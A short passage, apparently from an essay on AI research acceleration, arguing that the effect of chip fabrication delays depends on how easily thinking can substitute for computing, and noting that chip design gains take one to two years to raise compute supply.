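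How much the chip delays matter to AI research therefore depends on how easily thinking can replace computing, an elasticity that nobody has yet measured well. If the substitution is easy, software could improve enormously before the first AI-designed chip left the fab. If it isn't, growth in the supply of compute would eventually limit how fast research could speed up. Overlapping chip projects keep that supply growing every year, but a sudden improvement in chip design would take one to two years to increase it.
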